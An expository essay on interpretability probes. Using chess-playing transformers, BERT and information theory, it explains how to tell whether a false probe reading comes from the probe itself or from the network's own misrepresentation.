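# When a probe reads a neural network wrongly: telling the probe's error from the network's own misrepresentation

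## Wrong probe readings and where the fault can lie

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property of an input from a neural network's internal state. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement or the piece on a chess square. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. The internal state is a long list of numbers, and the probe turns it into something a person can check.

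Some probe readings are false, and the fault can lie with the probe or with the network. In a *decoding error*, the cause is the probe itself, its training data, the definition of its target or the place where researchers attached it. In a *misrepresentation*, a state of the network carries information about the property in general, but the rest of the network processes it as indicating a false value in this case. (Philosophers attach further conditions to the word, but this definition is enough to start with.) Researchers need a better probe to fix a decoding error, whereas a misrepresentation is a fact about the network, and often the one they built the probe to find.

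### Layers and activations

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, characters or chess moves, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to the vector at each position. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, transforms the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of methods for studying the inside of networks, write this as

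h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the vector after that layer's attention step. The vector at one layer and one position is an *activation*. The part of the network that receives a given activation and produces the output from it consists of the *downstream layers*.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two such networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input was the record of moves, one character at a time (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), and the only training task was to predict the next character. The networks were given no board or rules, yet more than 99% of their moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every one no longer matched any game in the training data by the tenth turn, so recall of whole games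 cannot explain this result. A natural guess is that the 512 numbers in each activation encode the position of the pieces.

### Training a probe and testing it

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's survey of the method, describes the standard setup. An original model f produces the activation f_ℓ(x) at layer ℓ for an input x. The probe g maps f_ℓ(x) to a property z, and learns to do so from a separate dataset of inputs with known values of z. For chess, we run the network on several thousand games, save the activation after each move, and use an ordinary chess program to work out which piece stands on each square. These piece positions are the activation's *true label*, and the two together make one training pair. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions fit the pairs.

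Researchers then test the probe on pairs left out of training, because a probe can fit its training pairs for reasons that don't carry over to new ones. Much of this work descends from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which studied Othello-GPT, a transformer that plays Othello. That study used 80% of its pairs for training and 20% for validation. Karvonen used 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for the test.

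A *linear probe* is a set of weighted sums. Karvonen's probe for one square multiplies the activation's 512 numbers by a 512 × 13 table of weights to get 13 scores, one for each class (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the *reading*. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, with one or more layers of hidden units between the activation and the scores.

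A linear probe can fail even when the activation fully determines the answer. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when the piece on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Another is +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. The piece is white exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two can express that, so a linear probe for "white" fails, while a probe with a few hidden units succeeds.

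A probe's *capacity* is the range of functions it can learn, and researchers disagree about how much a probe should have. Belinkov reports that some prefer simple probes, because a complex one may infer features that the network never uses, while others want the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the information in the activation. Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe unless there is a reason to use a more expressive one.

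A probe's accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. Karvonen's best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the test games, but the same kind of probe got about 75% on networks with random, untrained weights. *Emergent World Representations* reports that in Othello, a probe that always answers "empty" is right on 52.95% of squares.

High accuracy shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that some probe can predict it from activations, whether or not the network uses it. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak. Belinkov quotes early researchers who took low accuracy as a sign that the property was absent, an inference that Barez and colleagues list among the inappropriate uses of probing.

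### The pawn on e5

All of this concerns averages over many inputs. It is harder to tell whether the probe or the network is at fault for a single false reading. In an invented example, a transformer has learned to continue chess games written as pairs of start and end squares, so that e2e4 moves a piece from e2 to e4. It is White's turn, and the only piece between White's rook on e1 and the square e7 is White's pawn on e5. A linear probe after layer 6 reads e5 as "empty". The network then continues with e1e7, which moves the rook through the pawn.

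There are at least eight possible explanations for the wrong reading, and in most of them the fault is in the probe. The reading alone therefore doesn't show that the network no longer represented the pawn.

The probe may have too little capacity, as in the example of the two signs, but adding more does not always help. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for social bias in language models, finds that nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones at the sample sizes of a realistic audit. It identifies three measurable causes of failure: too little signal, too few samples, and a geometry that a linear readout cannot use. A probe with too much capacity can memorise its training pairs, and its answer for a new position is then close to noise. Researchers check for this with a *control task*, which has random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising them.

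The probe's training data may be unrepresentative. In most collections of games, e5 is more often empty than not, so "empty" is the safe guess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess transformers and measured this bias. On a network trained with 500,000 random games, the probe read about 84% of all squares correctly, but only about 60% of those that held a piece or that it read as holding one. The probes got worse at identifying pieces as games went on, but the growing number of empty squares kept overall accuracy high. Weighting occupied squares 2 to 20 times as heavily in the probes' training helped only a little. A false "empty" is therefore a mistake to expect from an ordinary probe, which is a reason to suspect the probe before the network.

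Training data can also cause a wrong reading if two properties always coincide in it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes fitted only where the network gives the true answer. In such data, the labels "true" and "what the network will answer" are identical, so adding more of it cannot separate them. Where the two differ, the probe can fail even though the activations still contain the information about what is true.

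The fault can also lie in how the probe's target is defined. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same for chess networks, where linear probes worked with "mine" and "yours" but failed with colours. Confusion about colour can also make a probe read an occupied square as "empty". Suppose the activation makes it 60% likely that a pawn stands on e5. A probe that cannot tell the pawn's colour gives 30% to a white pawn and 30% to a black one, so "empty" becomes the most likely reading at 40%. Defining the target by colour does not always make probes inaccurate. Balogh and Jelasity did so, and their best separately trained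 probes still got about 97% of squares right. Truth probes have a similar problem, since they may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges about its own probes.

Researchers may also have attached the probe at the wrong layer or the wrong position in the sequence. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, the readings were most accurate at layer 6, while the 16-layer network reached comparable accuracy only at layer 12. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that some characters in a game score carry little information about the board, and that partway through a move, such as at the "f" of Nf3, there is no clearly correct board state.

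If none of this is to blame, the fault is in the network. The activation may carry no information about e5 in positions like this one, so the probe gives the most common answer. Or the activation may generally carry information about e5 but, in this case, be in a state that the downstream layers treat as an empty square. Only this second case is misrepresentation. The activation may also be correct but misused by the downstream layers. That would explain the rook move but not the reading, which would need a separate fault in the probe.

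Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, provided that researchers change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Capacity too low | A small nonlinear probe trained on the same pairs reads "pawn" on held-out positions, while a linear probe fails however one redefines the labels |
| Capacity too high, so that the probe memorised | Readings are near-perfect on training positions and poor on held-out positions from the same source, and the probe fits random labels just as well |
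| Unrepresentative training data | Errors cluster in kinds of position that were rare in training, and disappear when the same probe gets more of them |
| Target differs from the network's own variable | The same linear probe on the same activations reads correctly once the labels change, for example from "white/black" to "mine/yours" |
| Wrong layer or position | A probe of the same design, with the same labels, reads "pawn" at another layer or at the end of the move |
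| Information absent from the state | No probe at any layer beats guessing about e5 in such positions, although the same probes detect a property known to be present |
| False representation | Many different outputs fit an empty e5 at once, and changing the activation to "pawn" corrects them together |
| Correct state, misused by later layers | A better probe reads "pawn" from the very activation that precedes the illegal move, and strengthening "pawn" in that activation leaves the move as it was |

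Several of these can be true at once. Low capacity and a mismatched target are especially easy to confuse because a nonlinear probe fixes either one, so the second half of the first row is needed to tell them apart.

Current advice covers part of the list. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report control tasks, use minimal probes, show results for all layers rather than only the best, repeat experiments across random seeds and data splits, test causal relevance, and distinguish information the network encodes from information it uses. These steps do not check whether the target matches the network's own variable or what the training data consist of. Belinkov had already noted that the effect of the probing dataset was not well studied.

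### True label, reading and output

Much of the sorting can begin without a new probe, by comparing the true label with the probe's reading and the network's output. A network that continues chess games outputs moves, so we have to infer from them what it represents on a square such as e5. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes giving the network the game so far plus a start square, then checking which end square it predicts. With a bishop on f1, a prediction of g1 suggests that the network does not represent the piece as a bishop, since bishops cannot move that way. A prediction of g2, where another piece stands, suggests that the network does not represent that other piece. For e5, an end square of e6 would fit a pawn. But a prompt with e5 as the start square already implies that the square is occupied, so the probabilities of moves that cross e5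 or land on it seem to be better evidence.

Balogh and Jelasity make the comparison for the whole board. They take three sets of moves: those legal on the true board, those legal on the board the probe reads, and those to which the network gives at least 1% probability. For each pair of sets, they divide the number of moves in both by the number in at least one.

Suppose a pawn is on e5. The probe's reading and the network's output can each be right or wrong. When both are right, there is no error to explain, but that doesn't show that the network tracks the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point to earlier work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. After one opening, it predicted a move that it rejected after a different opening that led to the same board. They conclude that a network can make almost entirely legal moves, and a probe can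 decode its board almost perfectly, even when the network is probably memorising statistics of its training sequences.

When the probe's reading is correct but the network's output is wrong, the fault may lie in the layers after the probed one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid, and it answered YES every time. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96 (the chance that a random valid case scores higher than a random invalid one). The model's final scores for YES and NO ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89, but every case fell on the YES side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

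When the reading is wrong and the output is right, the probe is the first thing to suspect. This combination is common. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of two older language models with the readings of linear truth probes on three sets of questions. On two of the three sets, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Still, a right output counts against the probe only if the output depends on the property being probed. For example, if a probe misreads which piece is on e5, a legal knight move on the far side of the board isn't evidence against the probe, because the move is legal whatever is on e5.

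In the invented case, the combination of a false reading and an illegal move looks most like misrepresentation, but does not prove it. The two errors may coincide by chance. A probe that is 99.6% accurate per square gets about one square wrong in every four boards, so anyone who looks for a false reading behind an illegal move will fairly often find one. A shared cause is a bigger worry. A strange position can be hard for the network and also rare in the probe's training data, so that each fails for its own reason. Balogh and Jelasity produced such positions on purpose, using an opponent that always chose the legal move that maximized the probe's errors. Their standard network trained on Lichess games sometimes played illegal moves against this opponent, but only 19% of those moves were legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too, so the false readings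 alone cannot explain them.

The rook move from e1 to e7 fits the board that the probe read, but it also has other explanations. Balogh and Jelasity sort their networks' errors into seven types and regard only two as clear signs that the network's board is wrong: moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. Jumping over a piece is ambiguous, because a network with a correct board would make the same error if it had learned poorly how rooks move. Pieces missing from the network's board are therefore harder to diagnose than imaginary ones. A network can reveal an imaginary pawn by moving it, but a missing pawn will mostly lead to ambiguous errors.

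Suppose the network applies the rook rule correctly and really did act as if e5 were empty. The downstream layers may still have got this from a part of the activation that the probe ignores, or from another position in the sequence. The network would then have misrepresented the square somewhere, and the probe's reading would have matched that misrepresentation by luck. Linking the reading to the misrepresentation requires an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing the activation to see how the output changes.

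### Correct readings from a network that is wrong

A probe can also mislead by reporting the correct position when the network represents it wrongly. Its training labels come from the true board. If the network no longer represents a pawn that is still on the board, a faithful reading of that square would be "empty", but training penalises that answer.

An activation may contain enough information to work out the truth without representing the truth itself. For example, a probe with enough capacity can work out from traces of the move e4e5 that a pawn stands on e5, whether or not the rest of the network does. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on the correct results of sums read them with over 90% accuracy, even when the model gave a wrong answer. The experiment does not show whether the probes recovered a result already in the activations or learned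 to add the operands themselves.

Linear probes reduce this risk but don't remove it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that enough random features of an input make almost any smooth property linearly decodable. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe could read two variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. A chess board is harder to decode than two smooth variables, and Karvonen's 75% accuracy on untrained networks suggests that random features alone are of limited help there.

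An activation can also contain a correct trace that the network doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their networks together with a board probe, and on ordinary test games the best of these probes read practically every square correctly. The moves that the networks favoured agreed much less well with the true board. Part of that gap is harmless, since a network trained on good games gives little probability to moves that are legal but poor. Balogh and Jelasity propose probes that represent the network's knowledge instead of the truth. Labels for such probes are hard to get, because a chess program supplies only the true board and no other source supplies the board as the network represents it. The nearest substitute is the network's output, which depends on much besides the board.

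## Theory: when an error belongs to the network

Researchers need an account of what makes an activation stand for one thing rather than another before they can look for errors in a network's representation of the board. Philosophers were working on this problem long before probes existed, mostly with people and animals in mind. Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford, has turned part of their work into a test for language models.

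### What makes a state false

Harding builds on ideas that many philosophers of cognitive science share, and uses Shea's (2018) theory in particular as a model. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea asks how a physical state inside an organism or machine comes to be about something outside it. He starts from what such states are supposed to explain, which is why the organism or machine succeeds when they represent correctly and fails when they misrepresent. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in a pattern that depends on where the rat is, and the rat's brain uses this pattern to work out a route to food. The rat gets to the food if the pattern fits its location, but sets off in the wrong direction if the pattern fits some other place.

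The puzzle is that nothing in the firing itself marks it as false, since it has the same effects inside the brain whether or not the rat is where the cells indicate. Similarly, an activation that usually occurs when e5 is empty affects later layers in the same way when a pawn is on e5.

As Shea explains, correlation alone doesn't determine what a state means. Every state correlates with many things, often more strongly with its immediate causes than with the distant thing it is about. A chess network computes its activations from the record of moves, so they correlate at least as well with the moves as with the positions of the pieces.

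Defining meaning by correlation also rules out error. Suppose someone mistakes an odd-looking fox for a dog. If their "dog" state means everything that produces it, it means "dog or odd-looking fox", so it was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. One could defend the network in the pawn example the same way, by claiming that its activation meant not "e5 is empty" but "e5 is empty, or holds a pawn in a strange position like this one", which is true.

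A related problem arises when a probe looks for "white" in a network that encodes "mine", but there the network has made no mistake. An account of misrepresentation has to separate that case from a real error. One family of theories separates them by how the rest of the system uses the state. If the downstream layers respond to the activation just as they do when e5 is empty, by allowing rook moves through e5, then "empty" explains their behaviour as well as the longer description does.

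How a theory allows for error also depends on how it defines information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that the philosopher Fred Dretske used a very strict definition, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. A state that carries the information that e5 is empty could then never occur with a pawn on e5. Dretske allowed for error by separating representing from carrying information. On his account, a state represents what it carried information about towards the end of a learning period, and it can later occur when what it represents is not so. Looser definitions, such as Harding's, require only that a state make something more probable, so they allow for error more directly.

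### Three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding divides the network at the probed activation. The encoder turns an input x into the activation h(x), and the decoder, made up of the downstream layers, turns h(x) into the output. Harding also specifies a task, which consists of a set D of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For the chess network, D might be several thousand game records, and the measure might be the share of probability that goes to legal moves.

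The activations for all the inputs in D, taken together, represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an individual activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories can share, and not as a complete theory of representation.

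The first criterion concerns the whole set of activations because a single activation is a fixed list of numbers, and something that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty. An activation carries information only as a member of a set, and only relative to some way of decoding that set.

This is also why misrepresenting a property differs from carrying no information about it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees carries no information about the temperature, while a working thermometer that hangs in the sun gives a false value. If the activations across D carry no information about e5, the network has no representation of e5 that could be false. Harding mentions two ways a misrepresentation can come about. The encoder half may go wrong, or it may work as usual on an input unlike those it was trained for. (Some philosophers would not count the second as misrepresentation.)

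The distinction depends on the choice of D, which Harding leaves to the researcher. Suppose a network tracks e5 for thirty moves and then loses it completely. Its activations carry information about e5 if D covers whole games, so a late activation that the downstream layers treat as "empty" could count as a misrepresentation. If D covers only late positions, the activations carry no information about e5, and the same activation is a case of ignorance. A claim of misrepresentation therefore needs evidence that probes work on inputs like the one in question, not just on average.

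Harding's test for information is a successful probe, one whose average loss on held-out inputs is below some threshold. The test for use is an intervention that makes probes less certain about the property and leaves everything else alone. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. In Harding's example, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" before the intervention. If the intervention removes information about number, the two should end up near 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would be no evidence that the model uses number, even if the output were worse, because the model still prefers the singular.

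### Modify, control and correct

For an error to count as misrepresentation, the intervention has to push the activation towards the truth, as the downstream layers interpret it. That interpretation is hard to determine, even though researchers know every weight in those layers, because the layers process many properties at once and no step produces a separate label for e5.

Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the downstream layers. For each property, there is a set G of probes that decode it in a way those layers plausibly could. The downstream layers count as interpreting an activation in a certain way if every successful probe in G gives that reading. So when one linear probe reads "empty", we learn only how one candidate decoder reads the activation. If another probe in G reads "pawn" from the same activation, the definition doesn't determine how the downstream layers interpret it.

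An intervention a takes an activation and returns an edited one. Harding's first requirement, the *modify* condition, says that the edit moves the stand-ins towards a chosen distribution q over the labels:

KL(q ‖ g(a(h(x)))) < KL(q ‖ g(h(x))) for every successful g in G

Here g(h(x)) is the set of probabilities that probe g assigns to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same, and large when the second gives little probability to something that is likely under the first.

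The *control* condition says that the edit leaves other properties alone. For every other property, and every successful stand-in g for that property:

KL(g(h(x)) ‖ g(a(h(x)))) ≈ 0

A *correct* intervention satisfies both conditions, with q set to the true label distribution. Under Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents a property if and only if a correct intervention on it improves the output in an expected way.

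On the chess board, the true distribution gives "pawn" a probability of 1, so the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gives to "pawn". If an edit raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.22. The edit should not change the readings of the probes for the other 63 squares and for the side to move. If the network then stops favouring e1e7, the activation had misrepresented e5.

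The words "in an expected way" exclude improvements that have nothing to do with the pawn. An edit that made the network avoid all rook moves would also get rid of e1e7. If the edit has put the pawn back, e5e6 should become more likely too.

### BERT and the waltzes

Harding's own example is about grammar. BERT is an older language model, trained to fill in masked words. Harding imagines a version that researchers have trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with a linear classifier on top that gives the probability of "grammatical". It wrongly rejects this sentence:

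*John danced waltzes across the room.*

Suppose someone suggests that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb, as in "she waltzes across the room". Harding notes that this invented explanation need not be plausible, since what matters is how one would test it.

We first pick an activation, such as the one at "waltzes" after the sixth layer. We train several probes to read parts of speech from activations at that layer, and keep those that do well on held-out sentences. Suppose they all read "verb" from the chosen activation. The true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1, so we edit the activation until every probe gives "noun" a higher probability. We also check that the outputs of probes for other properties, such as whether the word is plural, have hardly changed. Then we run the remaining layers on the edited activation. If the probability of "grammatical" rises, the explanation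 holds for this activation. If it stays the same, the error may lie at another layer or position, or the explanation may be wrong.

Harding suggests that interventions with other targets can also test an explanation, since the explanation implies what effects they should have. Suppose BERT classifies a second sentence, "She waltzes across the room", as grammatical. Editing BERT's representation of "waltzes" towards "noun" should lower the probability of "grammatical". If that probability rises here too, the edit probably favours "grammatical" whatever the sentence.

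Even in this small example the control condition is hard to meet. If "waltzes" is a noun, it is the object of "danced", so its part of speech is tied to the structure of the whole sentence. An edit that changes the part of speech but preserves the structure may leave the activation encoding a noun in a verb's place. Harding accepts that control will always be approximate. Researchers have to choose a finite list of properties to hold fixed, and they can compare an edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If two properties cannot be separated, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents, which leaves the disjunction problem unsolved for those properties.

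### Which probes can stand in for the network?

The definition depends heavily on the set G, and Harding calls its membership an open problem. Two suggested constraints, both provisional, are that the probes should be linear and that none should be larger than another of the same type that does at least as well.

If the set of probes G is too narrow, it may leave out the decoder that most resembles the downstream layers. An edit can then change every probe's reading without changing how the network uses the activation, and researchers will miss a real misrepresentation. In the control condition, a narrow set can lead them to find a misrepresentation that isn't there, because an edit can disturb another property unnoticed and improve the output that way. If G is too broad, it includes probes that decode the property in ways the network doesn't, and there may be no edit that changes all their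 readings and nothing else. In practice, Harding advises training several successful probes and treating them as a sample from G.

Requiring the stand-ins to be successful creates a further difficulty, because success here means agreement with the true labels. This requirement favours probes that recover the pawn from traces of the move e4e5 over probes that make the same mistake as the downstream layers. The favoured probes are poor stand-ins for those layers when the layers are mistaken. If such a probe already gives "pawn" a probability of nearly 1, a correct intervention has almost nothing left to change. Neither of the two constraints prevents this.

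Neuroscientists have relied on a similar assumption. They train classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person is looking at, and often conclude that the brain region represents whatever the classifier can decode. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. The dictum rests mainly on the idea that a linear classifier resembles the way neurons read each other's signals, so anything it finds must be in a form the brain can use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does.

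Their best evidence comes from regions whose function is already well understood. Most cells in V5/MT+, an area specialised for visual motion, encode the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet one brain-scanning study they cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The difference seems to come from a bias in how the early visual areas respond that has little to do with how they encode motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. In macaques, brain scans did not reveal a face's identity in regions where single-neuron recordings show it is strongly represented.

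Ritchie and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which people judged the shapes of objects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In the lateral occipital cortex, the category of the shape was decodable when people answered correctly but not when they made a mistake. In earlier visual areas it was decodable either way. This suggests that, of these areas, only the lateral occipital cortex drives the answers. Ritchie and colleagues don't think such a match between decoding and behaviour settles the matter, since a region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. They would prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the activity, such as one that predicts slower responses when the activity lies close to the boundary between two categories.

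Not all of this applies to artificial networks. Each point in a brain scan averages over a block of tissue more than two millimetres wide, whereas researchers can read every number in an activation exactly. But a linear probe on 512 exact numbers can still use information that the network itself does not use.

Harding's definition handles this better than the decoder's dictum does, because it also requires the output to change. But a successful correction is more informative than a failed one. If correcting the activation repairs the output in the expected way and leaves other properties alone, that is hard to explain unless the stand-ins had something to do with how the network interprets the activation. If the output does not improve, either the activation was fine or the stand-ins were the wrong ones, and the definition does not distinguish the two. As a positive control, researchers can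 take inputs that the network handles well, use the same probes to push the activations towards a false label, and check that the output gets worse in the matching way. Without this control, a failed correction is weak evidence about whether the error was the network's.

### A true reading that is not confident enough

Taken literally, the definition also counts some states that are not false as misrepresentations. Suppose a pawn stands on e5 and every stand-in gives "pawn" a probability of 0.7 there. An edit raises this to 0.95, which lowers the divergence from the true distribution from 0.36 to 0.05 and so meets the modify condition. Suppose also that control holds and that the illegal rook move becomes less likely, which is an expected improvement in the output. Under the definition, the activation then misrepresented e5, even though "pawn" was already the most probable label before the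 edit.

This result is defensible, because Harding describes misrepresentation as a case where the downstream layers take the input to have a label distribution different from the true one, and 0.7 differs from 1. But Harding also describes an incorrect representation as one that leads the downstream layers to treat the input as having a label it does not have, and that isn't what happens here. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a day when it rains could have been more confident, but did not predict a dry day.

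The simplest repair is to require that the stand-ins' most probable label be false before the edit and true after it. This brings back a sharp boundary, so a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 can count but one from 0.55 to 0.95 cannot. That drawback seems acceptable when the aim is to explain a false reading, because the question is then whether the network represented the wrong value or only weakly represented the right one. Researchers could report the stand-ins' probabilities before and after the edit so that readers can apply either standard.

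### Borrowing a state from another input

To change one property, researchers often replace an activation with one from an input that differs only in that property, rather than editing the activation directly. Harding objects that matching the inputs this way doesn't guarantee that the swap satisfies either the modify or the control condition. To satisfy modify, the new activation must itself represent the property correctly, and to satisfy control, it must represent everything else just as the original did. Networks are known to treat some inputs differently even when they look equivalent to people.

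The problem is worst when we are looking for misrepresentation. We want to know what the network would have done if this activation had been correct. Swapping in an activation from another case shows what the network does with that activation, which may be different.

In chess, one could look for a second game that reaches the same position by a different order of moves, and after which the network plays legally. If substituting the activation from that game corrects the rook move in the first, something in the original activation was probably at fault. The fault need not concern e5, because the two activations may differ in how they represent other squares or in what they retain of the earlier moves. One legal move is also only modest evidence that the substituted activation represents e5 correctly. Probes could check this, but the swap would then depend on the same stand-ins as a direct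 edit.

### Should the capacity for error be a criterion?

Not everyone counts misrepresentation among the criteria for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature, and none of them involves error. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, which means the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. The state also plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

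Yetman argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure on their own. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round relative to the compass will reliably get lost, because of how they use the map. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, so the capacity for error cannot be essential to representation. This argument seems weaker than the map examples, because a state of the same type could have been false, even though we would not then call it knowledge.

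Harding keeps the criterion because people want to explain the failures of language models, and presumably to fix them. The maps would be a serious problem for the claim that every failure is due to misrepresentation. In the first version of the paper, Harding came close to that claim, writing that "it is precisely misrepresentation which explains its failure" on a given input. In the later version, Harding calls misrepresentation one source of failure and says it usually, but not always, makes the output worse. Shea also allows for other causes. In a reply to critics, Shea says that the physical properties of the states involved, rather than what they represent, explain some behaviour, for example after brain lesions.

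Yetman also accepts that representations can be inaccurate, and the highway example depends on it. The two sides disagree about whether a state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. Whichever side is right, we need the notion of misrepresentation to locate the source of a false reading. Yetman's conditions can establish that a network represents e5, but not whether it represents e5 incorrectly in a particular game.

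A network that misuses its own representations, like someone holding a map the wrong way round, causes trouble for Harding's test, because the test judges an activation by its effect on the output. Suppose the activation misrepresents e5 as empty, and the network has also learned badly how rooks move. Correcting the activation may then leave the rook move e1e7 as likely as before, and the activation would wrongly fail to count as a misrepresentation under Harding's definition. Testing several outputs that depend on e5 makes this less likely, since a network that mishandles rooks may still correctly handle the pawn's own advance, or a bishop whose path runs through e5.

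Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to only one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and a good account of representation should be just as general. Harding ties the criteria to a task to avoid the dispute over whether a language model's states mean anything apart from human interpretation. As a result, whether an activation counts as a misrepresentation can depend on how the network's output is judged. For example, a network might be trained to imitate beginner chess players, who often overlook a bishop in the far corner. An activation that leaves out the bishop might help it to predict their moves. Adding the bishop back to the activation would then make the network worse at imitation but better at avoiding blunders, so the original activation would count as a misrepresentation for the second task but not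 the first.

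## Theory: what a probe's average loss can show

Harding's tests rely on successful probes, meaning ones with a low average loss on held-out inputs. That average depends on both what the activations contain and how well the probe reads them. Information theory lets us write these two parts as distinct terms, but it doesn't give us a way to measure them separately.

### Surprise, measured in bits

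Suppose researchers choose positions so that e5 is occupied in exactly half of them, and train a probe to give the probability that e5 is occupied. In each position, the probe's loss is the *surprisal* of the true label, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the probe gave that label. If that probability is 1, the surprisal is 0 bits; if it is 0.5, 1 bit; and if it is 0.125, 3 bits. (The divergences in the last section's chess example used natural logarithms, so they were not in bits.) The average surprisal over all positions is the *cross-entropy*, the loss that probe training usually minimises.

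Write T for the property and R for the activation. Four more quantities are needed:

- The entropy H(T) is the average surprisal for someone who knows only how common each label is. For a balanced yes-or-no property it is 1 bit.
- The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average surprisal that remains for an ideal predictor, one that sees the activation and knows the true probabilities p(T|R).
- The mutual information I(T;R) is H(T) − H(T|R), the amount by which seeing the activation lowers the ideal predictor's surprisal.
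- The divergence KL(p‖q) is the extra surprisal, on average, from using the probe's probabilities q in place of the true ones.

### The same loss from different activations

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use these quantities to split the loss. With E for the average over positions, we multiply and divide by p inside the logarithm and collect the terms:

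loss = E[−log₂ q(T|R)]

= E[−log₂ p(T|R)] + E[log₂ (p(T|R) / q(T|R))]

= H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

= H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

Suppose the probe for e5 has a loss of 0.5 bits. The activations may carry 0.5 bits about the square and the probe may read all of it, since 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. Or the activations may carry 0.9 bits and the probe may fall 0.4 bits short of the ideal predictor, since 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. We can't distinguish these cases using the loss alone, and we can't calculate the divergence directly because the true probabilities p are unknown.

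The loss does set a lower limit on the information. A divergence is never negative, so I(T;R) is at least H(T) minus the loss, or 0.5 bits here. This holds for the true average loss, but a probe can get a lower loss on its own training pairs by memorising them. The loss sets no upper limit on the information. It would be 1 bit if the activations carried nothing about e5, or if they carried everything in a form the probe could not read.

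This helps with an old dispute over whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task, a question raised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) calls this a false dichotomy, while Zhu and Rudzicz defend it because either a large I(T;R) or a small KL(p‖q) can lower the loss. Each side seems right about a different claim. However well a probe has learned its task, its average loss on new inputs cannot fall below H(T|R), so a low loss does require information in the activations. But when two layers or two networks give different losses, the difference may come entirely from how well their probes learned.

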